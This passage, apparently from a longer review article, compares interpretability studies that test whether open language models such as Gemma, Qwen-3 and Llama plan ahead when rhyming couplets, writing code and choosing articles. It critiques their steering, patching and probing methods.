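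The feature dictionary for Gemma also limits what we can conclude from the negative result. It covers only the components that process each token separately, and has about 426,000 features, compared with 30 million in the dictionary for Haiku. Even the larger dictionary revealed planned words in only about half of Haiku's poems, so failing to find one in a single poem would not be unusual for Haiku either. Because the pipeline subtracts features from one layer and one token at a time, a plan stored in several places could also survive each subtraction.

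The pipeline showed that, in one line, no group of features promoting "habit" shaped the words before it, which is not enough to establish that Gemma improvises its rhymes. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) provides better evidence about the model, from an experiment on the base version that didn't use a dictionary. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. This makes it less likely that the dictionary just missed a plan at the line break, though the model could still keep one elsewhere.

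### A comma and the number after it

Nainani and colleagues then turned to programming, which is well represented in Gemma's training data. They used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, each with tests that a correct program must pass, and took the first 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned model solved.

One exercise asks for a function that sorts pairs such as ('English', 88) by their second element. Gemma writes

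`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from zero, so x[1] is the second element. While the model is predicting the comma after "marks", features that promote the later token "1" are active. The earliest of these is in the first layer, at the word "sorted". When the researchers subtracted these features, the model wrote a closing parenthesis instead of the comma. The resulting code, `sorted(marks)`, sorts the pairs by subject name and fails the tests. The features count as planning because subtracting them changed both the next token and the tokens after it, and "1" never appeared. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1".

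However, the three changes are not separate pieces of evidence. A closing parenthesis ends the expression, so anything that switches the model from the comma to the parenthesis also removes the rest of the line, including the "1". The experiment shows that features promoting "1" influence the comma, but not that they do so because of the "1". For instance, they might respond to sorting by some special rule, which makes both a comma and a number likely.

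The team reports no control in which they subtracted features for some other number, or random features, equally strongly. If the parenthesis appeared then too, the result would have little to do with "1". They also tried several strengths for each group, and the definition requires only one to work.

A feature that merely supports fluent text could pass, because subtracting it may make the model write a simpler program, which often lacks the later token. The "can't say" class catches only severe damage, as when the researchers subtracted features for a minus sign and the model produced line after line of quotation marks. Milder damage that leaves readable code counts as evidence of planning. The researchers noticed that some features met both conditions even though only one of each feature's ten top tokens appeared later in the text and the others seemed unrelated to the task. They suggest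 stricter criteria for these features.

#### A plan that comes before the problem

Another of the team's examples is harder to defend. Given the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", the model writes the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The team traces the model's plan for the "2" to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instruction.

But a language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "find" can't depend on later words such as "tetrahedral". Another exercise in the study begins with the same words but continues with a request for tuples divisible by k, so the activations at "find" must be identical in both. The feature may well influence what the model writes later, for example by affecting how it processes the rest of the request. It can't be a plan for this formula, though by the team's account it meets both conditions.

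The definition allows this because a feature only has to promote a later token and affect the text before it, not depend on the task that makes the token useful. Comparing the feature's activity on prompts with different goals would have exposed the problem. The problem doesn't invalidate every positive result. A third exercise asks for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, and the earliest feature promoting "sort" appears in a middle layer after the model has read the whole request. Without that feature, the model wrote a program that returns only the largest digit and never sorts the list.

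### Base and instruction-tuned versions

The pipeline labelled 13 of the 60 exercises as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. The team excluded the "can't say" cases from its figures and reports spending much of its effort on ambiguous ones. The verdict could also change from one token to the next within an exercise, and the paper doesn't explain how the team combined these verdicts into a single label. We can therefore infer little from the proportions about how often Gemma plans when it writes code. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when it plans and when it improvises.

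The team then gave the same 24 exercises to the base version, which solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. If its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 exercises, all six would have fallen among the planning ones only about 1.3% of the time, so the difference is probably not luck. But exercises that call for planning may be harder, and the team did not compare exercises of equal difficulty.

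They also ran the pipeline on the base version, which often still planned by their definition, but badly. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign, and it wrote the incorrect formula 1 + 2(n − 1). Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct one. Repairing a program this way is more impressive than breaking one, since random damage seldom produces a correct formula. But the incorrect formula contains a minus sign, so the intervention may have worked just by making that formula harder to write. The incorrect formula also contains a 2, so a feature for "2" doesn't show that the model was planning to write the correct one.

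On the largest-number exercise, the base version had features for "max" and never sorted the digits. Suppressing the "sort" features in the instruction-tuned version led to the same failure. Nainani and colleagues conclude from such cases that instruction tuning improves the choice of plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

The choice of dictionary favours that conclusion, because the team used features trained on the base model for both versions. They acknowledge that this may cause some mismatch, though they cite earlier work in which such dictionaries usually transferred well. But if instruction tuning had created new planning features, a dictionary trained on the base model would be the least likely to contain them. The examples show that the base version has some of the same features. Testing whether instruction tuning also adds new ones would require a dictionary trained on the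 instruction-tuned version.

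## Rhyme planning measured across model families and sizes

Nainani and colleagues based their conclusion about rhyming on one line from one small model. Four studies published in 2026 tested open models on many more couplets and reached very different conclusions. Maar and colleagues call planning universal in the 23 models they tested, the smallest of which has 1 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* reports a planning site at the line break in only one of 14 models. Hanna and Ameisen describe models that select a rhyme early but do little to prepare the line for it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported a planning site in two small models and later corrected the claim.

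Maar and colleagues, like Hanna and Ameisen, require that the model form a representation of the target word before writing towards it (forward planning) and that the intermediate words lead up to the target, as they do in Haiku (backward planning).

### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues define a plan as successful if an early representation influences the target word and the words in between make that target more likely. The target can be a whole rhyme family, such as the words that rhyme with "light".

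They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, and set aside 20 of each for testing. To steer a model from family A to family B, they computed

v = 1.5 · (average activations on lines ending in B − average activations on lines ending in A)

and added v to the activations at a single token in a single layer. For each model and pair of families, they used the layer and token where this worked best. They then sampled 50 second lines for each test line. In most models, the steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one. Steering did much worse only in the base versions of Gemma-3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which also rhymed worst without it.

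Steering often changed the rest of the line as well as its last word. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma-2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the changed words prepare the rhyme, the team deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model complete what was left. In the example, it would be given only "Soaring above bathed in a golden". The rhyme the poem needs can't be determined from this text alone, so if the model still tends to add a word from the right family, the intermediate words must make that family more likely. All 23 models added such a word more often than chance, which the team estimated from how often words from the other families appeared. With steered lines, words from the new rhyme family appeared about as often as words from the original family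 did without steering.

This clever test has a low threshold. Any excess over chance counts as backward planning, so a model could pass by preparing only the last two or three words, as in "in the night". The steering direction may carry meaning as well as sound. If many of the lines for "light" are about the night sky, the direction could bring stars and darkness into the second line, making "night" a natural completion. The team reduced this risk by replacing lines when a rhyme family's examples too often ended in the same word.

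### The rhyme word and the line break

Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. Steering there is close to changing the prompt. If the activations on "wing" resemble those on "light", the model will rhyme with "light" whether it chooses the rhyme immediately or at the end of the second line.

Maar and colleagues' test with the first line removed is much better evidence of planning than the success of their steering. They argue that steering could not have a predictable effect on a later word unless the steered position contained a planning representation, but by that reasoning, any part of the prompt that affects later words would count as a plan.

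The line break is a more interesting place to intervene because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B, both base and instruction-tuned. In these models, it changed the intermediate words much as steering on the rhyme word did.

In Gemma-2 9B, the team also found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". Across a sample of 100 couplets, it tended to be active on the line break after the first line, when the rhyme was still to come, but not on the one after the second. Both line breaks follow words with the same sound, so the activity on the first is probably not just left over from the word before it. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active on the line break, and steering at that position does not work in that model.

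Two attention heads carry much of the information from the end of the first line to the words of the second. In four couplets, the team gave these heads the outputs they would have had under steering and changed nothing else. This reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the model's preference between two continuations. The heads attend to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line, but they significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end.

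These models seem to store mainly a sound at the line break. Attempts to steer them towards one of the rhyming words "night" and "light" changed the chosen word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3 27B, though this test was reported for only one first line. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had features for particular words such as "rabbit".

### A rhyme that is present but unused

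A probe may be able to predict the rhyme word from a model's activations at the line break even if the model doesn't use that information there. *Where's the Plan?* therefore distinguishes two findings. A position has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word from it much better than from other positions. The stricter finding, a causally active planning site, requires that swapping the activations at that position redirect the rhyme.

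The researchers tested 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word the model would write, and tested them on another 200. The last word came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes for a token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in couplets the probes at the line break did far better.

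They also did better than probes at the first token of the second line, and this advantage grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3, the advantage was clearly above zero in the largest models but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters. Taken alone, these results suggest that large models generally plan rhymes at the line break.

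The patching experiment gave a different answer. It used five pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", so that the rhyme changes but the meaning hardly does. Each prompt also supplied the opening words of the second line, for example "and hoped that". The researchers copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the completed line rhymed with "fear". These are the rates for some of the models when they replaced the activations in all layers at once:

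| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3 27B was the only model whose rhymes depended on the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that the rhyme word lost most of its influence around layer 30, as the line break gained influence. The line break's effect peaked at 63% in layer 33 (confidence interval 48% to 78%).

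In Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the rhyme word worked in every layer, which makes the zero results more informative. Even when the patch comes in a late layer, after information about the original rhyme has had many layers to reach the line break, these models write the new rhyme. They seem to take the rhyme from the word itself and make little use of the copy that the probe found at the line break.

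Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap outside poetry. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the prompt's last token predicted which of four animals would appear, with F1 scores between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then replaced all of that token's activations with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, that animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases.

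#### Five heads in Gemma-3 27B

To find out how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3 27B, *Where's the Plan?* ranked attention heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching a single head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions. A stricter version changed only what these five heads pick up from the rhyme word and produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the rate from replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so it is too early to tell whether the same five heads are used for every rhyme.

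These heads carry information about the rhyme to the line break, and the two heads in Gemma-2 9B carry it from there to the second line. Together, the two sets of heads make up part of the route that Lindsey and colleagues' graphs could not show, although the two models may work differently.

The paper's abstract says that Gemma-3 27B "causally relies" on the rhyme at the line break, but an experiment by Maar and colleagues on this model qualifies the claim. They blocked attention to the line break, to the rhyme word, or to both. The model could no longer do the task well when both were blocked. It still rhymed and prepared its lines well when only one was blocked, although it prepared them best when neither was.

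Patching gives the model two conflicting rhymes and shows which one it follows, while blocking attention removes one source of the rhyme and shows whether the other is enough. Gemma-3 27B follows the line break when the two sources conflict, but it can still rhyme without it.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if the same representation causes it to produce both a later word or concept and a context that suits that word or concept. In their task on choosing between "a" and "an", a model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant".

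The experiment tested Qwen-3 models of increasing size on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", the more common article. Performance improved with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

The researchers then looked for features that represent the coming noun while the model is choosing the article. Removing these features made "an" less likely where the model had correctly chosen it, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had failed to choose it. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often got the article wrong. Multiplying random features did not help. The effect on "a" was almost zero, perhaps because a model can choose the more common article by default.

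Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the feature for "accountant" promotes "an" directly. When they changed the noun features while holding all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. The noun features therefore work largely through other features, including some that promote an article. This is good evidence of backward planning over one word, at least where the usual article would be wrong.

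In a second task, if five dogs are there and four leave, the model should write "there is 1 dog". Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but did not use it in time to choose the verb. Models with 8 billion or more parameters always chose "is" correctly. In a third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect.

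Maar and colleagues ran similar tests by steering models at the end of a question. In all 23 models, steering towards an answer such as "heart" also shifted the article from "an" to "a". This is weaker evidence that the noun determines the article, because they computed each steering direction from questions whose answers all take the same article. The direction may therefore encode the article as well as the noun.

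Their test of "is" and "are" in Gemma-3 27B addresses this problem, with mixed results. When they steered from the answer 3 towards 1, the verb changed in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. On one question, the steered model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they wrote "is" for the model instead of steering it, it never continued with "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. But when they steered from 1 towards 3, the verb changed in 52.8% of cases and the number never did. In that direction, the model seems to have chosen the verb without planning the number.

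### Looking back near the end of the line

Couplets require preparation further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then had the models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels also counted. The researchers then traced which features led to the last word in up to 100 successful couplets per model.

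The larger models show little sign of planning when they begin the second line. A few tokens before that line ends, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme's sound into the second line, and the model produces a word to match.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features that mark the approaching end. Strengthening them early made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words sooner. Some lines rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Weakening the features in these models made fewer than 20% of couplets rhyme, where all had rhymed before, and the text remained fluent. The timing of the look back therefore seems important to how these models rhyme.

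To test forward planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, about 40% of the lines then rhymed perfectly with the new sound. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but this alone does not show that they changed to suit the new rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen compared the steered line with the original one. They removed the last word from each, kept the steering on, and let the model finish both. If the steered line had set up the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more easily from it. The model did about equally well on both, so the researchers conclude that backward planning is weak.

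The researchers found a few exceptions in the 14-billion-parameter model. In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", were active shortly before that word, often when the line needed a phrase like "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes produced whole phrases to fit the word. The result depended on how much the features were strengthened.

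### A planning site next to the rhyme

Jacopin set out to repeat the Haiku experiment on two small base models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts consist of four lines with the last word missing. One of them ends

*She wandered in the dark about,*
*And found a hidden passage*

Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and added one for another word, such as "around", at one token at a time, then measured the probability that the added word would come next. In Gemma, intervening at the last token of the prompt gave "around" a probability of about 46%, compared with about 5 in 100 million at any other token. Across 136 combinations of prompts and words, the last token had the largest effect in 70%, but the probability of the added word reached 10% in only nine. In Llama, the effect was also concentrated on the last token in 36 of 44 combinations.

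The first version of the paper, from April, called this token the planning site. But only the missing word comes after it, so intervening there cannot show whether that word influences earlier ones. Even in a model that improvises, a feature that promotes "around" should have its greatest effect just before the model chooses the word. In Haiku, the corresponding intervention worked at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

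Jacopin corrected this in July. In the revised version, Jacopin calls the last token a "commitment site" and reports that, in further experiments, the same intervention at the line break had no causal effect in these models. The original result shows that the effect depends on position, which is a much weaker claim than that the models plan.

The paper also claimed that planning cannot be detected without features like those Lindsey and colleagues used, because six other methods had failed on Gemma-2 2B. Maar and colleagues succeeded with simple averages, but they used a different test. Jacopin usually intervened just before the rhyme and counted a success only if one particular word became the most likely. Maar and colleagues could intervene at the end of the first line and accepted any word in the rhyme family. In the revised paper, Jacopin acknowledges that the original test was too strict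 and limits the claim to the six methods.

Jacopin's own definition concerns the network's layers more than the poem's words. In "prolepsis", the model commits to an answer in its early layers, attention heads pass it on, and no later layer reverses it. Recalling a fact can also meet this definition. The paper suggests that Llama's 16 layers are too few to commit to a rhyme this way, while Gemma's 26 are enough. The evidence is thin. Skipping Gemma's last four layers reduced its rhymes from two couplets in ten to none. If the true rate were still two in ten, that would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Jacopin now presents the role of depth as a hypothesis.

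### Different verdicts on the same models

Several models appear in more than one study:

| Model | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | *Where's the Plan?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | Plans; steerable at the rhyme word and the line break | Not tested | Planning site at the line break |
| Qwen-3 8B and 14B | Plan; steerable at the rhyme word | Forward planning, little backward planning | No planning site at the line break |
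| Qwen-3 32B | Plans; steerable at the rhyme word | Tested only for rhyming ability | No planning site at the line break |
| Gemma-3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B | Plan, but less reliably; steerable at the rhyme word | Not tested | No planning site at the line break |

Maar and colleagues and *Where's the Plan?* largely agree on what happens in these models. Both find that intervening on the rhyme word changes the rhyme, and that intervening on the line break changes it only in Gemma-3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* also repeated its comparison of the largest models using steering instead of patching, and found the same pattern. The two papers' conclusions differ because Maar and colleagues accept that a plan can be located at the rhyme word, while *Where's the Plan?* counts only effects at the line break as evidence of planning.

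*Where's the Plan?* and Jacopin both found that the line break has almost no influence on the rhyme in Llama 3.2 1B. For base Gemma-2 2B, Jacopin's experiments with features agree with the earlier result that swapping all the activations at the line break hardly ever changed the rhyme.

Larger models aren't necessarily more likely to use the line break, since Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use it and Gemma-2 9B does. *Where's the Plan?* did not test Gemma-2 9B, so its finding that only Gemma-3 27B has such a site applies only to the 14 models it tested. The researchers leave open which aspect of architecture or training makes the difference.

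The two findings on backward planning in Qwen-3 are harder to reconcile, because both studies removed the last word of a line and let the model complete it. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line, so that only the intermediate words could favour the rhyme, and counted any effect above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, which already gave the model the rhyme, and tested whether the new intermediate words helped any further. Maar and colleagues could therefore detect a small effect that Hanna and Ameisen's test would miss.

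The interventions also differed, in that Hanna and Ameisen identified sound features with a rule that misses many of them, whereas Maar and colleagues used the whole average difference between two sets of lines. The most plausible reading of both results is that these Qwen-3 models prepare their rhymes a little, perhaps mostly in the last few words. That would fit the features Hanna and Ameisen found for phrases such as "in the night".

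### Whether looking back counts as planning

Suppose a model writes most of the second line without regard to the rhyme. Near the end, it attends to "fright" in the first line, retrieves the sound and writes "night". This is planning under some of the definitions but not others.

The sound stored on "fright" meets Maar and colleagues' definition of forward planning because it already encodes a property of the target word, and changing it changes the target. Backward planning also requires the intermediate words to favour the rhyme, so a model that looks back only when choosing the last word would not meet this requirement. Hanna and Ameisen likewise regard the sound features at the end of the first line as forward planning, but count them as planning in the full sense only if the model also prepares a suitable context.

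*Where's the Plan?* applies its definition less consistently. As worded, the definition makes the rhyme word a causally active planning site in nearly every model tested, since replacing the activations there redirects the rhyme. But the paper contrasts these models with planning and describes them as conditioning on the rhyme word throughout. Its conclusions depend on an additional requirement, that information about the rhyme must first move to the line break. For Jacopin, a model that looks back just before the rhyme could count as committing early, because "early" refers to layers.

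None of these verdicts is enough to classify the case as look-ahead. The sound of "fright" is first of all a property of a word already written, and the model would presumably represent it in prose as well. Retrieving it to choose "night" is therefore improvisation. But a model could consult "fright" from the beginning of the line and choose "bathed in a golden" because a word like "light" can follow. That would be look-ahead even if the model represented the sound only at the word "fright".

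Knowing where a model stores the rhyme doesn't settle whether it plans. *Where's the Plan?* counted how often the last word changed to the new rhyme, but not whether the words before it changed to fit. Its negative results show that 13 models don't take the rhyme from the line break, but leave open how far those models prepare for the rhyme.

For the same reason, its positive result for Gemma-3 27B would not be enough without Maar and colleagues' test. When they steered this model at the line break alone, the intermediate words favoured the new rhyme about as much as when they steered at the rhyme word. Gemma-3 27B therefore meets both requirements, as does Gemma-2 9B, and the results for these two models are the closest known counterparts in open models to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.
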